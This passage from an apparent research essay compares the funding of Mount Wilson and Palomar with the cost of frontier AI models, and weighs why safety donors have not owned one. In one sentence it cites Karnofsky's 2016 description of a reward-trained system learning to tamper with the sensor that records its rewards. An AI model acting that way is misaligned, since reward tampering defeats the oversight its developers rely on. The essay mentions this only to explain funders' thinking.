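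Money alone might not persuade a company to agree. The $3.89 million that the NSF gave Keck equaled about an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Keck needed help with instruments and could spare a few nights without giving away anything of commercial value. An AI company would risk its trade secrets for a sum it would hardly notice, so a government would probably have to offer much more or require access by law.

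If donors owned a frontier model, safety researchers would not automatically stop depending on an owner's permission. The donors' own researchers could examine the weights, plan long projects and publish without asking a company, but everyone else would depend on the donors' rules. As the owner of Mount Wilson, the Carnegie Institution could let Hubble return to the same telescope for decades, but it could also turn Burbidge away.

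## Was ownership too expensive?

The simplest explanation for why safety donors do not own frontier models is that they could not afford them. Whether this is true depends on the year and on how much of a model's cost one counts. The great telescopes were expensive too, though inflation since the 1920s makes this easy to miss.

### Palomar's $6 million today

Consumer prices give the lowest modern equivalent for the Rockefeller pledge of 1928. The price index was 17.2 that year, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, and 337.5 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026). The pledge is therefore worth

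$6 million × (337.5 ÷ 17.2) ≈ $118 million.

The American economy has grown much faster than prices, so the pledge looks far larger when scaled to national output than when adjusted for inflation. Output in 1928 was $95.5 billion, according to *Gross National Product in Current Prices for United States*, a table in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. Six million dollars was 0.0063 per cent of that. Output in 2025 was $30.8 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, and the same share of that is about $1.9 billion. The two tables define output slightly differently, and their figures for 1929 are 3 per cent apart, but correcting for this would barely change the result.

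A third method uses wages, because skilled labour is the main cost of building an observatory. In *The Long Space Age*, MacDonald (2018) applied this method and the share-of-the-economy method to 40 American observatories and endowments. The table shows four of his results in 2015 dollars.

| Observatory | Date | Original cost | Adjusted for wages | As a share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
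| Lick | 1876 | $700,000 | $188 million | $1.51 billion |
| Yerkes | 1895 | $349,000 | $85 million | $400 million |
| Mount Wilson | 1910 | $1.45 million | $253 million | $775 million |
| Palomar | 1928 | $6.55 million | $386 million | $1.20 billion |

The wage figure best reflects the effort of building a telescope, but the share of the economy better reflects what patrons could afford, since the largest fortunes tend to grow with the economy. By that measure, the gift for Palomar was worth nearly $2 billion, and the gift for Lick was worth more.

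These gifts took very different shares of the patrons' funds. James Lick, the richest man in California in the 1870s, left 17.5 per cent of his estate for his observatory. The Hooker telescope took just over 2 per cent of the $22 million Carnegie had by then put into his institution's endowment. The Palomar pledge was the largest single grant any Rockefeller body had made, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

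### The cost of one training run

A developer can buy the chips for a training run or rent them. A buyer still owns the chips when the run ends, so charging their whole price to one model would overstate its cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, instead count the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. They estimate that a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year, because better chips become available. The cost of using the hardware is then approximately

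*V* × (*H* ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where *V* is the value of one chip when training starts, *H* is the number of chip-hours, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip loses value.

By this formula, training GPT-4 on the Navigation Fund's H100s would cost about $11 million in lost value (14 million chip-hours on chips worth $21,000 each). Renting them would cost $27 million, and buying all 24,000 cost $500 million. The $11 million figure applies only to a buyer who can first raise the $500 million and then find other uses for the chips.

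OpenAI trained the real GPT-4 on older hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final training run cost $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Using the same method, they estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra, the next most expensive model they examined, cost about $30 million to train.

GPT-4's final run therefore cost less than Palomar by every measure. Even the hardware cost less than half as much as Palomar relative to the size of the economy at the time. A donor as ambitious as the Rockefeller boards could have bought that hardware.

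Costs were rising quickly, however. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models came out. They found that the cost of such runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei expected costs to rise even faster. He said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

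### Where the $4.6 million for GPT-3 comes from

Accounts of AI's rising costs often start with a $4.6 million figure for GPT-3 that Chuan Li calculated. Li, chief science officer of the cloud company Lambda, published the calculation on 3 June 2020, according to Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*. In 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy repeated the figure as if it were OpenAI's own spending.

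Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, worked out what the training run would cost at the lowest price he could find for renting a V100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI had used. The run required 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. He assumed that one V100 could perform 28 trillion FLOP a second, so a single chip would need

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 355 years.

At $1.50 an hour, 355 years of chip time costs $4.66 million. That was Lambda's own price, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Li did not know the terms and was still waiting for OpenAI to publish details of its equipment.

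The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Li noted that when training language models, special circuits on the V100 could make it up to four times as fast as its ordinary peak of 14 trillion FLOP a second. That is twice the speed he assumed, and it would halve the bill to about $2.3 million. His estimate also covers only one successful run. The $4.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what an outsider would have paid to repeat GPT-3's training with OpenAI's finished recipe, but not of what OpenAI spent to create the model.

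The same confusion affects later figures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives $191 million for Gemini, more than six times what Cottier and colleagues estimate for Gemini Ultra's final training run. They found that using cloud rental prices roughly doubles the estimated cost on average, so two estimates for the same model can differ widely if their methods differ.

### Experiments, staff and running the model

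A laboratory has to pay for failed attempts, smaller trial models and tests before it has a finished model. Cottier and colleagues estimate from the records of several projects that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, they also estimate that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, counting the shares that companies give their employees. Electricity accounted for only 2 to 6 per cent.

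A rough estimate of the full cost of development is therefore

*m* × *R* ÷ (1 − *s*),

where *R* is the cost of the final run, *m* allows for experiments and *s* is the staff's share of the total. If experiments double the computing and staff account for 40 per cent, the full cost is 3.3 times that of the final run. On these assumptions GPT-4 cost about $130 million to develop. A nonprofit might pay less, because it has no shares to offer, but only if researchers accept lower pay, as most of OpenAI's first recruits did.

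Once a model exists, a research group can run it fairly cheaply. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it would have to process about 900 billion to use as much computing as its training did. A research group that put a billion tokens through it would use about 0.1 per cent of the computing used in training.

Companies have much larger running costs because they serve millions of customers. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. By comparison, all 40 items in MacDonald's survey of 120 years of American astronomy total $9.7 billion as a share of the 2015 economy, or about $16 billion as a share of the 2025 economy. A donor who wanted a model only for research could avoid most of what Anthropic spends.

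### Training costs and safety budgets

The table compares the cost of leading models with what donors were giving at about the same time. The figures for 2024 to 2026 are extrapolated from GPT-4's $40 million, multiplied by 2.4 each year, and are not estimates for particular models. The column for full development uses the factor of 3.3.

| Year | Model or plan | Computing | Full development | Donations for comparison |
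|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI's planned expansion to 5,000 GPUs | Up to $18 million in the first year | Not estimated | About $30 million a year to OpenAI from Musk and Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | $4.6 million at rental prices | $15 million | $137 million to OpenAI over its first four years |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | $40 million | $130 million | $500 million for the Navigation Fund's GPUs |
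| 2024 | Trend | $96 million | $320 million | $168 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety |
| 2025 | Trend | $230 million | $770 million | $351 million from the same funder |
| 2026 | Trend | $550 million | $1.8 billion | More than $1 billion expected from the same funder |

The estimate for 2026 is very uncertain. The final run could cost anywhere from $320 million to $980 million, based on the lower and upper growth rates from Cottier and colleagues. Their data stop at the end of 2023, and spending may have grown faster since. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 or more GPUs that were newer than H100s. Even at the price the Navigation Fund's company paid for H100s, that many GPUs would cost at least $2.1 billion, before networking and buildings.

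In each year from 2024 to 2026, the final training run alone would have used between half and two-thirds of the largest safety funder's commitments, and full development would have cost about twice those commitments. These ratios barely changed because the funder's commitments grew sixfold over the two years, about as fast as the cost of training. Full development was therefore already too expensive for the funder's annual budget in 2024, before this growth in costs.

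The other safety funders would not have closed the gap comfortably. Manifund's estimates for 2026 put the other large funders' total at about $730 million, with some money counted twice. Together, all the funders could have paid for roughly one frontier model, but not for research on it.

Annual budgets understate what the donors could have spent, since Moskovitz and Tuna own far more than they give away in a year. The full development of GPT-4 would have cost less than 2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes, and buying all of the model's hardware would have cost 10 per cent. The development figure is close to the share of Carnegie's endowment that went on the Hooker telescope. In 2022 and 2023, a very rich donor could have paid for one such model without giving up most other grants.

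### How long the instrument stays useful

A donor who bought a large telescope could expect it to lead for decades, as the Hooker telescope did for 32 years. Palomar's 200-inch telescope was the world's largest for almost three decades, until a Soviet telescope with a 236-inch mirror went into use in the mid-1970s. The astronomy programme StarDate also gives almost three decades, and MacDonald dates the end to 1976. Philanthropy Roundtable counts 45 years, from 1948 to the first Keck telescope in 1993, perhaps because the Soviet telescope performed poorly.

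Astronomers still use the 200-inch telescope every night, although it is no longer the world's largest, and they have fitted new instruments to the same mirror. Palomar Observatory describes the site as productive and relevant today.

Leads in AI are much shorter. On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, the median lead between 2024 and mid-2026 lasted about seven weeks. At the trend cost for 2026, a model that led for seven weeks would cost about $79 million per week of its lead. Palomar cost about $68 million per year as the largest telescope, even at the $1.9 billion equivalent.

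But a safety researcher does not need the best model every week. Replacing the model once a year would keep it reasonably close to the frontier. If the first model costs *P* and each replacement costs *g* times as much as the last, the total for *n* models is

*P* × (*gⁿ* − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1).

Suppose a donor had paid for a final run as large as GPT-4's in 2023 and a new frontier run every year through 2027. With *P* at $40 million and *g* at 2.4, the five runs would cost $40 million, $96 million, $230 million, $550 million and $1.3 billion, or about $2.2 billion in total. If the price had stayed at $40 million, they would have cost only $200 million, so rising costs matter much more than the need to replace the model each year. Fully developing all five models would cost about $7.5 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

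The chips would still be useful after the model lost its lead, so the owner would not have to replace everything each year. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, GPUs bought for $500 million would still be worth about $360 million after one year and $100 million after five. The owner could train several models on them, or rent them out. But each new frontier training run needs more computing power than the last, so the owner would have to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier.

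Training a model costs far less if the donor accepts an older standard, and is then well within a foundation's means. Training Ai2's OLMo 2 32B would take about 840,000 H100-hours on the assumptions used earlier, or $1.6 million at the Navigation Fund's rental price. French public research agencies paid more than $3 million for the computing behind BLOOM, a 2022 open model about the size of GPT-3.

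DeepSeek's example suggests that donors could sometimes follow the frontier for much less than it costs to lead, but it does not show that a new nonprofit could have done the same with $6 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that the company claimed training costs of only about that much, a manageable sum for some nonprofits but twice EleutherAI's annual budget. Like the figure for GPT-3, this was the price of renting chips for the successful run and left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also learned from years of published work by other laboratories.

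### Telescopes also outgrew single patrons

Rising costs eventually changed who paid for the largest telescopes too. The W. M. Keck Foundation could still cover most of the cost of the Keck telescopes, but the most ambitious American projects since then have needed many partners.

The Giant Magellan Telescope, under construction at Las Campanas in Chile, will combine seven mirrors into an aperture of about 25 metres. The Carnegie Institution, which once paid for Mount Wilson almost alone, is now one member of an international consortium. Caltech and the University of California, with partners in Japan, India and Canada, plan to build the Thirty Meter Telescope, which has had major support from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. Each telescope is expected to cost more than $2 billion, and both projects have sought money from the National Science Foundation. In 2025 the agency moved only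 the Giant Magellan into its final design phase, which did not guarantee money for construction.

As a share of the American economy, these telescopes are not vastly more expensive than Palomar. A single patron might still be able to pay for one, but none has. The telescopes' builders have had to combine private gifts with university and government money and divide the observing time among the partners.

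Single patrons can still buy important telescopes if they choose a different design. In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which also funds AI safety, announced support for four new observatories. One, Lazuli, is a space telescope with a wider mirror than Hubble's. The three on the ground combine many small telescopes or radio dishes, which are cheaper to make than one enormous instrument.

Astronomers have had much longer than AI researchers to adjust to rising costs. Hale began planning the 60-inch telescope in the 1890s, and a group that joins a telescope project today may wait decades for the first observations. If the cost of a frontier model keeps rising at the rate it has since 2016, it will grow eightyfold even if a consortium of foundations takes only five years to agree on one.

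### When donors could afford a frontier model

Between 2017 and 2020, one large donor could have paid for a leading AI model. OpenAI's planned expansion cost less per year than its two main donors were giving, and developing GPT-3 in full probably cost a small fraction of what OpenAI had already raised in donations. OpenAI's leaders turned to investors because of what they expected to need later, and cost was a good reason to doubt that a nonprofit could stay at the frontier.

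In 2022 and 2023, a few people could still afford to develop a single model. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, and the Navigation Fund spent about the same on GPUs. Either sum would have covered the estimated full cost of developing GPT-4, if the funder could have recruited the researchers and rented most of the hardware. A cautious foundation with many other commitments could reasonably have refused to fund a model, particularly as nobody knew in advance that it would succeed.

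By 2024, staying at the frontier cost more than safety donors could sustain. They could have paid for one more training run with most of a year's grants, but the next year's run would have cost more than twice as much, and they had no customer revenue to cover it. Cost alone is enough to explain why they did not own an up-to-date frontier model from then on.

Charities' holdings in AI companies have again changed what they could afford. The OpenAI Foundation's stake and rights, worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, are about 90 times the estimated cost of developing a frontier model in 2026. If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the stake could on paper pay for a new model every year from 2026 to 2030, for about $104 billion in total. The 2031 model would cost $147 billion, more than the foundation would have left.

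That projection extends a trend far beyond its data, but other forecasts give similar sums. Berger and Oehlsen cite Epoch AI's estimate that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will cost about $200 billion, more than the foundation's entire holding. The stock that Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to charity, together with the company's own contributions, is worth about $250 billion and might pay for one such machine.

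Neither fortune is available as cash. The OpenAI Foundation would have to sell a large part of its stake to raise tens of billions of dollars, which could lower the price of the rest. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares. Both holdings would also lose value if AI companies did badly. Since 2025, though, charities as a whole have held enough wealth on paper to buy a frontier model and keep replacing it for several years. Safety funders still could not afford this from their ordinary grant budgets.

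## Reasons other than cost

Cost explains why safety funders did not own an up-to-date frontier model from 2024 onwards, but before then a large donor could have paid for one. No safety funder, including Open Philanthropy, appears to have published an assessment of whether to own a frontier model or a large cluster. Explanations of why funders owned neither are therefore partly inferred from what they wrote about other decisions and where their money went.

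### Too few staff and ready projects

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky set out the grants Open Philanthropy hoped to make. He expected to support academic centres, individual researchers, workshops, fellowships and policy analysis. He was open to other opportunities but did not mention a laboratory or a computing cluster.

At the time, Karnofsky thought that the risks did not apply to existing AI systems. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He described how a system trained to earn rewards might learn to tamper with the sensor that records them, though perhaps only if the system was quite sophisticated. If so, a donor who bought the best AI system of 2016 could not have used it to observe the problem, whereas Hale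 could promise his patrons that a larger mirror would immediately show fainter stars.

Open Philanthropy was also short of people. Karnofsky wrote that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones that needed little preparation. The shortage lasted for years. Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, later wrote in an online discussion that a lack of grant-makers had held back this work for a year or two, partly because people with the right technical knowledge were hard to hire. When his colleagues looked for grants they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. In 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had been slow to act on the growing value of technical safety research and was trying to catch up.

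These statements are good evidence of why funders gave slowly, but a lack of grant-makers does not by itself explain why there is no large instrument. One big grant can take less staff time than 50 small ones. The International Education Board pledged $6 million for Palomar in the year its president retired and its active programme ended. It could do so because Caltech had experienced people ready to build the telescope. A safety funder with few staff would have needed a similar recipient.

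### Who would have built it

Few people seem to have publicly asked safety funders for such a project. *Why don’t we just, like, try and build safe AGI?*, a short forum post, suggested that people concerned about AI raise a few billion dollars, hire the best researchers and build safe AGI before OpenAI or DeepMind could build AGI. In brief replies, commenters asked why the author did not do it personally and pointed out that much of the relevant research was already happening at those two laboratories.

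*Just Compute* proposed a charity that would raise billions of dollars to buy advanced chips and let academics and nonprofits use them. One reader asked why researchers would prefer time on the charity's cluster to cash, which they could spend at any cloud company or on something other than computing. One possible answer was that computing might soon become much more expensive, so a charity that bought chips early would save money. But the proposal's author conceded that running a data centre was probably too much trouble. The Navigation Fund got around that difficulty by setting up Voltage Park, but as a business with paying customers.

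Hale's requests were much more developed than either forum proposal. When he asked the Carnegie Institution for a 60-inch telescope, he already had the glass disk and an optician who could shape it, and he knew exactly what he would do with more light. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* reports that safety researchers outside the AI companies did not feel very short of computing, while those inside got a lot of value from having huge amounts. The outsiders had probably not imagined what they could do with more. The author guessed that safety research could absorb about $100 million of computing a year, but thought good founders and researchers were often harder to find than money. The post's long list of spending ideas does not include a model that safety donors would own.

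The field had people with some of Hale's abilities, but the scientists most able to build a frontier model could choose between donors and investors, while Hale had only donors. Sutskever argued for a much larger instrument in 2017, and OpenAI's leaders then looked for investors. Dario Amodei and his colleagues also turned to investors when they founded Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio is more like Hale because he is a senior scientist asking donors to support a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, but he launched it only in 2025.

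### Competition from companies

Models attracted investors because they can earn money. The 200-inch telescope had no paying customers, so the Rockefeller boards faced no commercial rivals in funding it. AI research was similar for a time. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2025 that the field had been "kind of sleepy" ten years earlier, which left room for philanthropy. Stella Biderman recalled celebrated papers whose authors had trained their models on a laptop at a conference. Jerry Kaplan, a former Stanford researcher who has studied AI's history, described a recurring pattern in which a new technique works, investors rush in, and their money distorts the field for a few years.

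Once investors arrived, nonprofits found it harder to keep their staff. Companies can pay people partly in shares, and *Don't default to nonprofit* lists this among the reasons to start a company instead of a charity. Ted Schmitt of the Allen Institute for AI said that the institute's more advanced engineers could almost certainly earn more at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They stayed because they cared about the work, but he admitted that this "only goes so far".

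The author of *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* worked out what it might cost to hire AI company employees to work on safety. In the most optimistic case, a funder could attract 50 extremely talented people at $100 million a year each, to match what Meta had offered, and about 200 more junior people at $10 million:

50 × $100 million + 200 × $10 million = $7 billion a year.

That is about seven times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Even these salaries might not be enough, because the best researchers already have plenty of money and many people are loyal to their employers.

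Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network concludes that philanthropists "can't play on the capital expenditure turf". He would rather pay for tools that detect deepfakes and systems for auditing models, which he compares to seat belts and catalytic converters. This is a clear argument against buying the machines, but he made it in 2025, after costs had risen, so it is weak evidence of what safety funders thought in 2017.

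Competition for staff was also weaker in OpenAI's early days, when it could recruit leading researchers for much less than companies paid. Commercial competition is therefore a good explanation of why a nonprofit could not keep a leading laboratory for long, but it does not explain why safety donors failed to start one earlier.

### Influence over somebody else's laboratory

Open Philanthropy sought influence over an existing laboratory, OpenAI, instead of starting its own. It explained its choice in *OpenAI general support* (2017), and part of its reasoning anticipated instrument dependence. It thought leading industry laboratories would be essential to creating an environment in which people could do technical safety research, especially if industry became more important relative to universities. It also hoped working closely with OpenAI would make safety research more respectable, improve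 careers in the field and help Open Philanthropy get to know leading researchers.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's funding, but was comfortable with the OpenAI grant because OpenAI had other significant sources of money. A new laboratory that belonged to safety donors would have depended on them for nearly everything, at least at first. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that many of its top grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from a single source.

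The preference for influence is the best documented of these reasons, because Open Philanthropy explained it when it made the decision. But it was comparing OpenAI with groups that worked only on reducing risk. It did not publish a comparison with a new laboratory of its own, so even this reason's link to ownership is an inference.

Critics of the grant did not necessarily want funders to build a laboratory instead. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If so, he argued, they drew attention and money away from smaller groups that were working on those problems, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A laboratory owned by safety donors could have had the same effect.

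Some funders did want independence from the companies, but they sought it by paying for independent researchers. In *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a safety fund argues that researchers outside the major laboratories act as a check on them, because outsiders may be more comfortable voicing dissent. The fund also wants more varied research methods, since the companies favour work that suits their strengths, such as experiments with current large models. Researchers who work on subjects the companies neglect may not need a frontier model at all. Funding such researchers therefore makes owning a model seem less urgent, but it does not help evaluators like METR, who have to test the companies' own models.

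### Fear of speeding up the race

Karnofsky warned in 2016 that institutions might take too few precautions if they raced to deploy powerful AI. Another frontier laboratory could make such a race worse. Its competitors might release their models sooner, and its discoveries might help less careful developers.

The opposing argument is that a careful laboratory could get ahead of a careless one. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* lists this among the beliefs that could make building AGI more reasonable, along with concern about competition from China. It also lists the belief that researchers need to experiment on big models before they can align bigger ones. As the post notes, this holds only if somebody will soon have bigger models that need aligning. Donors who build a frontier model for this reason therefore assume that the race will continue whatever they do.

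Fear of adding to the AI race may have discouraged safety donors from founding another laboratory, but it did not stop them from paying for frontier development. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

The fear of speeding up the AI race is an even weaker explanation of why funders did not buy large clusters. *Just Compute* argued that a charity that bought advanced chips would slow the leading companies by leaving fewer for them. The slowdown would probably have been small, but a cluster for safety researchers would hardly have sped up the race.

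The concern was reasonable. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 even the AI companies wanted someone to slow the race, although their business had become very lucrative.

### Keeping the weights secure

The owner of a frontier model has to protect its weights from theft, which could be expensive for a charity. No safety funder appears to have given this as a reason for not building a model, so it is an inference.

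Open Philanthropy considered secrecy as early as 2017. It wrote that OpenAI's original plan to distribute AI broadly might turn out well, but that institutions might instead need to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. It later supported research on the security of model weights and AI chips at think tanks including RAND and the Center for New American Security.

A model that donors had built for research would be particularly hard to secure, because it would be most useful if many outsiders could examine its weights, and each additional person with access would make a leak more likely. Security was a smaller problem when EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B to everyone in 2022, but a leak would be much more serious for a model that could help people design biological weapons or break into computer systems.

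### Did funders miss a chance?

Some people in the field believe that funders were too cautious. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, which a member of Apollo Research wrote in a personal capacity, argues that safety funders had allocated far too little money over the previous five years and had spent it far too conservatively.

Other donors' gifts support the view that philanthropy could have funded an advanced AI model. In 2018 Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million for a college of computing. This was two and a half times what OpenAI received in donations in its first four years, and more than twice the estimated cost of developing GPT-4. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was about twice the estimated cost of developing GPT-3.

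A nonprofit that owned a model like GPT-3 in 2020 could have let outside researchers examine the model's weights that year. Researchers instead had to wait until 2022 for the much smaller GPT-NeoX-20B.

The main reply is that a safety laboratory with a leading model in 2020 would, within a few years, have either fallen behind or turned to commerce to keep up. There are examples of both outcomes. EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open models, and OpenAI created a for-profit company.

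This argument is convincing against the view that donations could have kept a laboratory at the frontier, but less so if the aim was only to give outsiders a good model to study. EleutherAI has stayed a nonprofit, and its Pythia models were useful for research without being among the most capable.

Funders could also have attached more conditions to their money, as the General Education Board did at Palomar. Open Philanthropy could have asked OpenAI to guarantee access for outside safety researchers, although OpenAI might have refused. This seems a clearer missed opportunity than not founding a laboratory, because it would have required no extra money or new staff.

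In the post, the Apollo researcher calls for projects that spend $100 million or more on computing or API use so that AI agents can do safety research, and does not propose that safety funders own a model either. Funders could support much more research through such projects, but whatever researchers spent on API use would go to the companies, and the researchers would depend on those companies even more.

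### If money were plentiful

The table ranks the reasons by how well the evidence supports them as explanations of what safety funders did.

| Rank | Reason | Evidence | If money were plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funders preferred influence inside a leading laboratory | Open Philanthropy explained this in 2017, but did not compare it with building | Weaker, because funders could do both |
| 2 | Funders lacked staff and ready projects | Open Philanthropy's staff described both shortages | Would remain for some time |
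| 3 | Companies competed for researchers and machines | Strong for recent years, weaker for OpenAI's early years | Weaker, though some researchers would still not move |
| 4 | Few people proposed such a project | Few public proposals, but private ones may have existed | Probably weaker, as money would attract founders |
| 5 | Building could speed up the race | Funders worried about a race but paid for frontier laboratories anyway | Stronger |
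| 6 | Frontier weights need costly security | Inference only | The cost would matter less, but open access would still be risky |

Fear of a race would matter more because a richer safety laboratory would be a more serious competitor. The shortage of people would also persist. *Don't default to nonprofit* doubts that the number of human grant-makers can grow a hundredfold even if safety funding does, and the supply of people who can manage a large laboratory is probably limited in the same way.

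Some early obstacles have shrunk. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described a large amount of useful, concrete safety work that people could start. No safety funder appears to have announced a plan to own a frontier model, but the cost of training one has risen about as fast as the largest funder's commitments, so it is still hard to tell whether funders lack interest or money.
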